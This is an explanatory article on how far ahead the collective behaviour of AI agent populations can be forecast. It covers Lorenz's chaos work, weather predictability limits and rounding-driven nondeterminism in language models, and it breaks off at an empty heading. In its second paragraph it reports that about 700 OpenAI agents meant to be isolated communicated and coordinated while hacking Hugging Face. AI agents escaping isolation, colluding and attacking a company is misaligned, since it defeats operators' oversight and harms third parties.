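# How far ahead can the collective behaviour of AI agent populations be predicted?

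## What it means to predict a population of AI agents

An AI agent population is a set of AI agents, usually running on language models, that take one another's outputs as inputs. For example, one agent writes a post, another reads it and replies, and a third summarises the exchange for its owner. Many such exchanges produce collective behaviour, such as a claim spreading or dying out, a convention forming, or a group splitting into camps. How far ahead anyone can forecast this behaviour is an open question, and most of the concepts for studying it come from weather forecasting.

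Two cases from 2026 show why people want to predict how populations of AI agents will behave. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a virtual room of 1,000 agents, each choosing between two meaningless options. The agents came to agree even though agreement earned them no reward. *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate and coordinate while hacking the AI company Hugging Face. In both cases the outcome came from the group's collective behaviour, and whoever was responsible for the agents would have wanted to know it beforehand.

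### From a language model to a population

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A sampler divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and draws one token. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The temperature controls how random each draw is. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores 1 point higher than the other, the sampler picks the higher-scoring token in 73% of draws at temperature 1 and about 97% at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0 it picks that token every time.

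A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to answer. The context is everything the model can read in one call, including standing instructions, the prompt, earlier messages, documents and web search results. It has a maximum length. In an ordinary deployment, the model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is text that a surrounding program saves and pastes into later contexts. That program also makes the model an agent by calling it repeatedly and carrying out what it writes, such as sending a message or placing an order.

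Agents in experiments can be very simple. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) gave each agent a prompt of a few lines. It cast the model as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed it a post, stated how many of the accounts it follows supported the post, and asked for a YES or NO on sharing it. The temperature was 0.3. The agents had no memory, so an agent asked again about a post it had declined had no record of its earlier answer. Agents in real use have more context, including a history, a persona and the actual words of their contacts.

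A population of AI agents can form without anyone designing it. People send agents to shop, search and post for them, and the agents come across each other's output on the same sites, so what one agent does influences what others do next. Baumann and Starnini point out that whether a post spreads then depends on the dynamics of the whole population rather than on any single agent's choice.

### The state and its summaries

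To forecast a system, one must first define what it means to know its present state. A system's state is the value, at one moment, of every variable that its rules refer to. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the founding paper of modern chaos theory, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz represented this state as a single point in a space with one dimension per variable. As time passes, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. If the rules are deterministic, exactly one trajectory runs through each point, so the present state determines the whole future.

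The full state of an agent population includes every agent's context and stored memory, messages not yet delivered, the order in which the agents will act, and the settings of every model. People almost always want forecasts of summary quantities instead, such as the share of agents that hold an opinion or have passed on a post.

Even with the simplest agents, there are far more possible combinations of individual states than values of a collective measure. In a population of 1,000 memoryless agents, each of which either has or has not shared a post, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to arrange who has shared, a number with 302 digits. The proportion who have shared can take only 1,001 values. Many arrangements therefore give the same proportion, so a forecast can be wrong about nearly every agent and still get the proportion right.

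### Lorenz's rerun

The standard example of a forecast that fails despite perfect rules is an accident Lorenz had with a weather model. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates it to 1959, when he was working at MIT with a simplified model of 12 variables, not the three-variable model of his 1963 paper. In Lorenz's own account, reproduced in *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), he wanted a closer look at part of a run, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones.

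Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube, but when he compared the two runs line by line, he found that they had diverged gradually. They matched at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several. The difference kept doubling about every four days until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. It arose because the printout had rounded the numbers to three decimals, while the computer calculated with more.

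The arithmetic supports his claim. Rounding to three decimals changes a number by at most 0.0005. In forty days that error doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024, to at most about 0.5, large enough to change the first decimal place.

This growth of a small initial difference until two runs no longer resemble each other is called sensitive dependence. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which very small differences between two runs grow or shrink. If the runs start a small distance δ apart, after a time t they are roughly δ·e^(λt) apart. If λ is positive, the gap widens, and the system is chaotic provided its motion stays within bounds. If λ is negative, the gap closes and the runs end up alike.

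### The horizon formula

A limit on forecasting follows in one step. Let δ be the error in the forecaster's knowledge of the present state and Δ the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast expires at the time T when the one has grown into the other, so Δ = δ·e^(λT). Taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

In their long review *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues call T the predictability time. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* and trace the phrase "horizon of predictability" to Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for misleading the educated public about the determinism of Newtonian systems.

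Suppose errors double every 2 days, so λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. If a forecaster knows the present to within 0.1% and can tolerate an error of 10%, then Δ/δ = 100 and the horizon is ln 100 / 0.35, or about 13 days. If better instruments cut the initial error tenfold, to 0.01%, the horizon grows by ln 10 / 0.35, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so doubling the original 13 days requires measuring the present a hundred times more accurately.

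Because of that logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon only slowly. Angelidis and colleagues work with an even simpler system, the logistic map, in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes 4x(1−x) at each step and small errors double, on average, every time. Each extra decimal digit of precision extends a reliable calculation by about 3.3 steps, so a starting value with a hundred digits allows only about 330 steps. The growth rate λ matters far more than the quality of the measurement, since halving λ doubles the horizon.

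The predictability horizon depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as useful. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictable time horizon as the average time for which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. A stricter convention, which is also more practical for agents, sets the threshold at the accuracy of a baseline forecast. The predictability horizon is then the lead time at which a forecast of a stated quantity is no better than a stated baseline. For the share of agents holding an opinion, the baseline might be "the same as today" or the long-run average, and Δ is the baseline's typical error. A claim about a horizon has no definite meaning if neither the quantity nor the baseline is stated.

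The formula also rests on an idealisation. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (Vannitsem, 2017) stresses that Lyapunov exponents hold for infinitesimally small errors and infinite times, and that errors of realistic size grow in more complicated ways. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) explores the possibility that errors in weather grow faster the smaller they are, which would make the horizon strictly finite however good the measurements. Two conversations cannot differ infinitesimally, because the smallest possible change to a message is a single character or token. Experimenters can instead measure a divergence slope, the growth rate of finite differences over a limited number of rounds. This slope is an empirical stand-in for λ, and a positive value does not prove chaos.

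### One population, several horizons

A single system can have a short prediction horizon for one quantity and a very long one for another. Boffetta and colleagues illustrate this with two planets and a light asteroid that moves chaotically. Because the asteroid pulls faintly on the planets, the three bodies form one chaotic system with one largest Lyapunov exponent. Calculating the horizon from that exponent alone would suggest that the planets are as unpredictable as the asteroid, when in fact they can be predicted much further ahead.

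They show what goes wrong in a toy version, where a steady rotation receives tiny nudges from a chaotic variable that follows the logistic map. The coupling strength is 10⁻⁵, and the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰, in the chaotic variable alone. This error doubles at every step and reaches its maximum size after about 33 steps. After that, the chaotic variable acts on the rotation like random noise, and the error in the rotation grows with the square root of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. The prediction horizon for the rotation scales as one over the square of the coupling strength, which gives roughly ten billion steps here.

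An agent population might work the same way. The exact wording of the messages could become unpredictable within a few exchanges, like the asteroid, while the share of agents holding an opinion could remain predictable, like the planet. But the analogy requires weak coupling, meaning that the choice of words barely affects what the agents go on to do, and this has to be tested by experiment. The share also becomes hard to predict near a tipping point, where a small difference can determine which of two very different values it reaches.

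### Chaos, noise and ignorance

Sensitive dependence is only one reason why a forecast can fail, and the remedies differ enough that it pays to keep the reasons apart.

In deterministic chaos, the same starting state always leads to the same future, and predictions fail only because the starting state isn't known exactly. Measuring it more precisely extends the forecast slowly, with each tenfold improvement in precision adding about the same amount of time.

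Motter and Campbell report that Lorenz distinguished random systems from chaotic ones by whether more than one thing can happen next. In a chaotic system, only one can. Even a perfect measurement of the present would not remove the uncertainty caused by true noise, so the best available forecast is a set of probabilities.

A forecast can also fail because the forecaster does not know the rules the agents follow. The forecaster may misunderstand how agents respond to their neighbours, or may not have seen the operator's instructions to them. Such a forecast can be wrong from the first step, even if no error is amplified. Studying the rules corrects this kind of error, at least until someone changes them.

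Agent populations mix all three, and the border between chaos and noise depends on what counts as part of the state. A sampler's randomness normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. The draws are noise unless the seed is included in the state. Boffetta and colleagues describe the same choice for physical systems with randomness, where two trajectories can be compared under the same sequence of random events or under different ones. They find both comparisons useful, though the answers can differ greatly. For agents, the first comparison means changing one word and keeping the seeds, and the second means changing only the seeds. The first is hard to control, because once two replies differ in length, the same random numbers are used for different tokens. Researchers therefore need to know the noise floor of every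 such experiment, which is the difference between runs that should have been identical.

Interactions between agents complicate prediction. Xu and colleagues place complex systems between a mechanical clock and a roll of dice in predictability, and note that interactions can amplify or damp a disturbance. We may know the statistics of the responses well and still be unable to predict how large the response to a particular disturbance will be.

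### The question in two parts

Do agent populations have predictability horizons, and if so, how would one measure them?

The answer to the first part could be no for either of two opposite reasons. If differences between runs shrink because the agents pull one another toward the same outcome wherever they start, a forecast of that outcome holds at any lead time. If chance dominates from the first exchange, there may be no lead time at which a forecast of the details beats the baseline. Both can happen in the same population. In the room of 1,000 agents that Öz described, a forecaster could be confident that the agents would agree but, if nothing favoured either option, would have no better than an even chance of naming the one they would choose.

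Lorenz drew a related distinction between forecasts of the first and second kind, as the physicist Tim Palmer recalls in *Edward Norton Lorenz* (2008), an obituary for the World Meteorological Organization. A forecast of the first kind starts from the present state and predicts which trajectory the system will follow. A forecast of the second kind predicts how the system's long-run statistics will change when its conditions or rules change, as when climate scientists study how more greenhouse gas affects the weather in general. The horizon formula limits forecasts of the first kind. An operator who asks how rumours would spread if every agent had a longer memory is asking for a forecast of the second kind, which may be possible even when a good forecast of the first kind is not.

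In 1963 Lorenz could not tell from his theory how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, and wrote that the limit could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries. For a computer model, he proposed to find the limit by comparing pairs of runs with nearly identical starting conditions. For the real atmosphere, one can only wait for two days that instruments cannot tell apart and see how the weather after them differs. Experimenters can use the first method on a population of agents in a laboratory, because they can save the population, change one word and run it again as often as the budget allows. They can also build an ensemble from many such runs and score its forecasts against what happened. A population on the open internet, reading live pages and answering people, cannot be rerun, so its forecasters, like meteorologists, can only wait for nearly identical situations to occur.

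## Why weather forecasts have a limit

Scientists have studied the forecast limit of the atmosphere longer than that of any other physical system, so the atmosphere is the natural comparison for agent populations. Lorenz left the length of that limit open in 1963, but by 1969 he was arguing that it is a few weeks and that better instruments or computers would not extend it much, which is a stronger claim than that weather is chaotic.

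### Ordinary chaos and the real butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, such as that of Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963, better measurement always increases lead time. According to the horizon formula, lead time grows slowly as measurement improves, but a forecaster with good enough instruments could forecast as far ahead as any chosen date.

Lorenz's 1969 argument concerned fluids that move on many scales at once. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain turbulent eddies. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, recounts how Lorenz explained the problem in a 1972 talk. Errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still.

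These scales also affect one another. Suppose forecasters know every large weather system perfectly but know nothing about the eddies. The eddies soon alter the clouds, the clouds disturb the storms around them, and eventually the forecast of the large systems fails too. If forecasters also measure those eddies, the remaining errors are in smaller eddies, where they grow even faster. Each improvement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total extension can be finite however many improvements are made.

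Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect" because Lorenz's question about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas was the title of the 1972 talk and had nothing to do with the 1963 model. His example is a weather model that gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of its grid boxes adds 3.5 days, because errors on the newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as errors on the old one. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and infinitely many halvings would bring the total to 14 days. The forecast could run indefinitely only if the initial error were exactly zero.

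### Working the sum

Palmer's factor of one half is illustrative. In a real fluid, the factor depends on the energy spectrum E(k), which describes how much kinetic energy the fluid has at each scale. The wavenumber k is roughly one divided by the size of the motion, so small eddies have a large k.

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give a short derivation from units. Assume that the time t in which errors ruin the forecast at one scale depends only on k and E(k). The units of k are 1/length and those of E(k) are length³/time², so only one combination of the two gives a time:

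t ∝ (k³E(k))^(−1/2)

For the spectrum that Lorenz considered relevant to the atmosphere, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3). Then k³E(k) is proportional to k^(4/3), and t to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of a motion doubles k, which multiplies the growth time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If errors at the largest scale take a time t₀, the whole chain takes

T = t₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = t₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 t₀

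With a t₀ of five days, the total is about 13.5 days, and the first three terms account for ten of those days. If the chain starts at 10,000 kilometres, the tenth term represents motions about 20 kilometres across. Perfect knowledge of all smaller motions would add about three hours to the total.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the spectrum. With a slope of −7/3 instead of −5/3, each halving of scale multiplies the growth time by 0.79, and the total rises to about 4.8 t₀. With a slope of −3, every scale takes equally long, so each halving adds the same extra time, as in ordinary chaos, and the sum has no limit. A finite horizon therefore requires a long chain of scales in which the small ones disturb the large ones, and enough energy in the small ones to make their errors grow quickly.

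### The dispute over the argument

Lorenz's 1969 model used an equation for two-dimensional flow, which produces a spectrum with a slope of −3 when the forcing is at large scales, but he stressed the results for a slope of −5/3. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this mismatch the primary objection to his model. Their work also weakens the objection, because they found, as Leung and colleagues report, that predictability depends much more on the slope of the spectrum than on the type of equation.

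Leung and colleagues reconcile the finite limit with a mathematical proof that seems to rule it out. The proof shows that, for the standard equations of a viscous fluid in two dimensions, the forecast error will stay below any chosen tolerance until any chosen date if the initial error is small enough. But with a slope shallower than −3, the permitted initial error shrinks exponentially as a model resolves finer motions, and it stops shrinking only at the tiny scales where viscosity smooths the flow. The grids of atmospheric models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse to reach those scales, so the proof is no practical help to forecasters. Leung and colleagues also found a finite limit in simulations with a slope of −3, where Lorenz had expected none, and could not explain the disagreement.

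Durran and Gingrich (2014) doubt that the smallest scales matter much in practice. They studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors often spoil a forecast before small-scale errors have time to spread to larger scales. This is compatible with Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that the spread of small-scale errors becomes the main problem only once initial errors fall to about 10% of their present size. Until then, forecasters can still predict further ahead by reducing initial errors.

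### Where "two weeks" came from

The two-week figure is older than the 1969 argument and does not depend on it. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) traces the figure to a 1966 report by a US panel that included the meteorologist Jule Charney. The panel relied mainly on a global model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at UCLA, in which small errors doubled every five days. The panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

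At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The two-week figure therefore reflects ordinary chaos and the accuracy of measurements at the time, and halving the initial error would have added five days. Other estimates from the 1960s were longer. Some runs in the same report remained slightly predictable for 19 to 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial disturbance. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a first-hand account from a US research centre, describes a run in which, after three or four weeks, the storms were entirely different from those in the control run. Lorenz once wrote of "perhaps three weeks". Shen and colleagues conclude that the two-week limit is a reasonable extrapolation from early models but, like Moore's law in computing, is not a law of physics. Their criticism applies only to the number and leaves open whether the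 sum over scales converges.

Estimates of the doubling time shrank as models improved. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) lists four days for Lorenz's own 28-variable model of 1965, five in Charney's report and three for a more detailed model of 1969. Lorenz then measured it again using forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) already issued every day for one to ten days ahead. Any given date had one forecast made seven days before and another made eight days before. The two came from slightly different starting states, so comparing them showed how differences grow in the model.

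Over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, a gap of 25 metres in the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, a standard measure of the flow about five kilometres up, took 3.5 days to double. Larger gaps grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 metres, so Lorenz fitted the equation

dE/dt = aE − bE²

Here E is the size of the gap between the two forecasts. The first term makes small gaps grow exponentially. The second slows the growth as the gap widens, and stops it once the forecasts are no more alike than two states drawn at random. The fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small gaps. Measuring growth only after the forecasts are far apart will therefore underestimate the initial rate.

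Lorenz also found that ECMWF's forecasts diverged from the real weather about twice as fast as they diverged from one another. The difference showed how much a better model could still improve the forecasts.

Recent estimates of the limit are mostly a little above two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) collects several. In one study, cutting current errors in the starting conditions to a tenth extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments with pairs of nearly identical runs, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Ensemble forecasts, which average out some of the random error, kept some skill for about 23 days. Forecasts in practice fall well short of this. According to *Predictability Limit*, a Lab Manager news report on research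 led from Penn State, daily forecasts are reliable for nine to ten days, and new technology is expected to add four or five more over the coming decades.

All these figures are for large-scale patterns. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, gives shorter limits of one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone and one to two days for rain from individual storm systems. Palmer points out that the limit for even a single quantity varies with the weather, because some starting states are much more stable than others.

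### A hindcast that lasts a month

Vonich and Hakim dispute the limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network that takes two maps of the global atmosphere six hours apart and produces the map for six hours later. It can forecast weeks ahead by using its own output as input. They began with the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a past date, ran GraphCast forward and compared the result with the weather that had followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting maps had contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly to reduce it and ran GraphCast again. They repeated this many times, first fitting the forecast to two days of weather, then five, and so on up to 32.

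For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted maps cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the error fell in every case. For 61 of those starting times, fitted over the full 32 days, the hindcasts (forecasts made after the event) kept statistically significant skill for at least 33 days. They remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, which is a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal.

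Fitting the starting map for a 32-day hindcast requires the weather observed over those 32 days, so the same method can't be used to forecast them.

It is also weaker evidence of predictability than it looks, as the logistic map from the previous section shows. If you toss a coin 33 times and record the results, some starting value will make the map's first 33 values fall below one half for every heads and above one half for every tails. That starting value reproduces the record perfectly but doesn't help predict toss 34. Sensitive dependence makes the fit possible, because tiny changes in the starting value can move later values almost anywhere.

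GraphCast is harder to steer than that, because Vonich and Hakim could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match. This ratio overstates the difficulty, though, because weather maps six hours apart are very alike. Their corrections were about as large as ordinary errors in weather analyses, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests was too weak in the original maps. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from a more accurate starting state. But when they gave the corrected maps to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the correction was compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

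Beyond 14 days, the necessary corrections became too fine for 32-bit arithmetic, so Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, which is already far more than any weather instrument can supply. They present their result as proof that such starting states exist, but they have no method for finding one in real time. They think the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect them only weakly. If so, errors would not spread as strongly to the largest scales as Lorenz described. That remains possible, but nobody has yet issued a forecast that demonstrates it.

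### Good forecasts with the wrong error growth

GraphCast and competing models learn from about forty years of weather maps, and they match or beat models built on physical equations with a tiny fraction of the computing power. Several studies in 2026 tested whether small errors grow in these models as they do in physics-based ones.

Selz and Craig ran six AI models and ICON, a physics-based model, from sets of starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew within hours in stormy regions, spread outward and reached the largest scales after about two weeks. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth and no sign of a finite limit to predictability. Others showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some of these models the growth depended on the type of processor.

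*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models designed to produce ensembles. Differences spread to larger scales in all four, as they should, but the paper reports that the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this is thin, because in three of the models the small-scale differences started near their maximum size and had little room to grow. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with small-scale differences low enough to test for early growth, and they did not grow.

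In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that neural networks can miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out fast, small motions. A network then learns the average effect of these motions on the large scales without acquiring their errors. They tested this on a toy system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. When networks were trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables, they forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design that were trained on every variable at every time step showed something like a butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

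The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shortened, the growth of small differences became more like that in ICON, and the useful lead time fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is harder to interpret than that from the toy system, because the one-hour version must run 24 times to cover a day and its errors accumulate. Kieu likewise found that a simple network did better when it predicted the target date directly than when it took many small steps.

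A model can thus forecast well and still have the wrong error growth. In the toy system, where the true equations are known, the network with the coarsest data had a Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables about eight times too small. Someone who perturbed only that network would have concluded that the system was far more predictable than it is. This also weakens Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that the missing small-scale growth in AI models may reflect how the atmosphere works. Likewise, a simplified simulator of an agent population might predict how many agents will share a post and still give a badly wrong prediction horizon, so experimenters need to perturb the agents themselves.

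### Weather and climate

The limit of a few weeks applies to forecasts that start from the present state, but not to forecasts of the effects of changed conditions. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) called these predictions of the first and second kind. It introduced the terms for predictions about climate, defined as the statistics of the atmosphere over a long but finite period. Whether next winter will be colder than normal is a question of the first kind. Lorenz's example of the second kind was the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A prediction of that effect does not include when anything will happen, and it becomes a prediction of the first kind only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double.

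Error growth does not rule out the second kind of prediction. Suppose scientists run a climate model many times with today's carbon dioxide level and many times with twice that level. After a few weeks, no two runs in either set have similar day-to-day weather, but the two sets can still have clearly different average temperatures.

Even some forecasts of the first kind can extend beyond the weather limit if they predict averages. Sea-surface temperatures change more slowly than the weather above them, so Lorenz suggested that a forecaster who knows them might predict a season's average conditions without predicting any single day. ECMWF now counts El Niño, soil moisture and sea ice among the slowly changing influences that make such forecasts possible.

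Lorenz saw that the second kind has its own difficulty. He called a system transitive if it has only one set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has two or more and chance may decide which one prevails. He called an intermediate type "almost intransitive". These systems keep one set of statistics for a very long time and then switch to another without outside cause. He mentioned the conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are an example.

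Such long-lasting states make the near future easier to predict, since the coming decades will probably resemble the present. But they make the effect of a change in conditions harder to measure. If a model's climate can stay warm for a century by itself, a century-long run with doubled carbon dioxide may be warm for that reason alone. Lorenz concluded that the easier it is to predict a climate from its present state, the harder it is to predict its response to changed conditions, and that experiments on changed conditions should run for longer than the starting state remains useful for prediction. An operator who tests a new rule on a population of agents could face the same problem. If the agents keep a convention for thousands of rounds whatever the rule, a test of a few hundred rounds would mostly measure the effect of the convention rather than the rule.

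## How a small difference starts inside one language model

Lorenz's two weather runs diverged because the second started from numbers rounded in a printout. Rounding can also make a language model give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring token. The differences arise in the sums that produce the scores, and they usually don't change which token is picked. Occasionally one does, and the two runs then continue from different texts.

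### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of digits plus an exponent for the number's size. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should cancel to zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in random orders.

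Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. One common 16-bit format, BF16, holds between two and three significant decimal digits. Another, FP16, holds just over three, and the slower 32-bit format, FP32, holds about seven.

### Why other users change the answer

The same numbers added in the same order give the same total, so rounding makes answers vary only when the order changes. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, and got results identical to the last bit. The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Users know only their own requests, so the effect of the others is noise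 to them, although an operator who knows every request can regard the server as deterministic.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also varied the hardware. They ran models at temperature 0 in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model, working on maths problems in BF16, produced different texts in different setups for more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across setups was about 9 percentage points, or just under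 three problems.

### What deterministic inference fixes

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the GPU routines to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were then identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones. Its own method, which keeps more of the fast routines, reduced the slowdown to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the existing modes on a small Gemma model and found that the scores still changed with the batch, with how the server divided up a prompt and with whether it reused earlier work. The paper's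 own engine, which comes with machine-checked proofs, matched to the last bit in all 5,488 comparisons. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that moving to another type of chip can still change the result, because batch-invariant routines depend on the GPU's design.

An experimenter with fixed hardware can therefore reduce the noise floor of a laboratory population to zero, but must check that it is zero under the conditions of the experiment. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batching had no effect on one small model when its input was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of all positions for some batch sizes.

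### Near-ties

At temperature 0, rounding changes a token only if it reverses the order of the top two scores, so the chance of a change depends on the gap between them. Yuan and colleagues show one such reversal. In one setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a gap of about 0.12 points in score. In another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

Such near-ties are rare. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small model on texts singly and in batches of 32, then compared its choices at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and the gap at each had been less than 0.05 points. Only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. They cite rates of 0.3–1.3% for larger models. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) studies a different source of rounding differences and finds that 39.2% of divergences began at exact ties, which made up only 1.5%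 of all positions.

The chance that a token changes should therefore be roughly the chance that the gap is smaller than the rounding noise, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, this chance is proportional to the noise. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's comparison of number formats fits this well. BF16 had eight times as much noise as FP16 and changed 320 tokens, compared with 45 for FP16. FP32 had about 870 times less noise than FP16 and changed no tokens.

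### Plateaus and jumps

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how a tiny difference develops inside a language model before the model chooses a token. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32. They changed the embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent each input token, by amounts ranging from far below the rounding step up to 0.1. They then measured the change in the final internal state, from which the model computes its scores for possible next tokens.

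The paper distinguishes three regimes, depending on the size of the change to the input embedding. Rounding erases the smallest changes, so the output stays the same to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes survive, but rounding errors dominate the response. At a change of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, the difference grew by a similar factor whichever direction the embedding was changed in. Large changes outweigh the rounding, and the response depends on their direction, as calculus predicts. Switching to BF16 or 64-bit numbers moved the boundaries between the regimes, but all three regimes remained.

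When Islam and colleagues increased a nudge in tiny steps, the output stayed the same over long runs of steps and occasionally jumped. The median change was exactly zero, while the mean change per unit of nudge was between about 260,000 and 9 million.

Those huge averages are weaker evidence of chaos than they seem, because the jumps were small and dividing any jump by a tiny enough step gives an enormous slope. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the gap between the top two tokens stayed constant to four decimal places, so the jumps would not have changed the text. Averaging over 100 slightly different inputs also lowered one sensitivity measurement from above 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical maximum of 615, which suggests the excess was rounding noise.

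The same jumps matter, though, when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding of the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens were almost tied, then mapped which token scored higher after further changes of up to 10⁻⁸. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the map contained about 800 separate patches. They suggest that such instability explains many failures of multi-agent systems, but they ran no experiment with several agents.

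### A text as a trajectory

Physicists have begun to treat text generation as a dynamical system. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made small random changes to a prompt's embedding and let a small reasoning model continue at temperature 0. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs chose the same tokens for a while, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly.

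Jaca and colleagues regard this as a signature of chaos. But they could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent, because the distance between runs jumps rather than growing smoothly, so they propose counting the tokens until the runs first differ.

The experiment also limited how far back the model could read. With a medium-sized window, both runs produced enough identical tokens to fill it. The model could then no longer read the altered prompt, so the runs never diverged.

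### From a token to a decision

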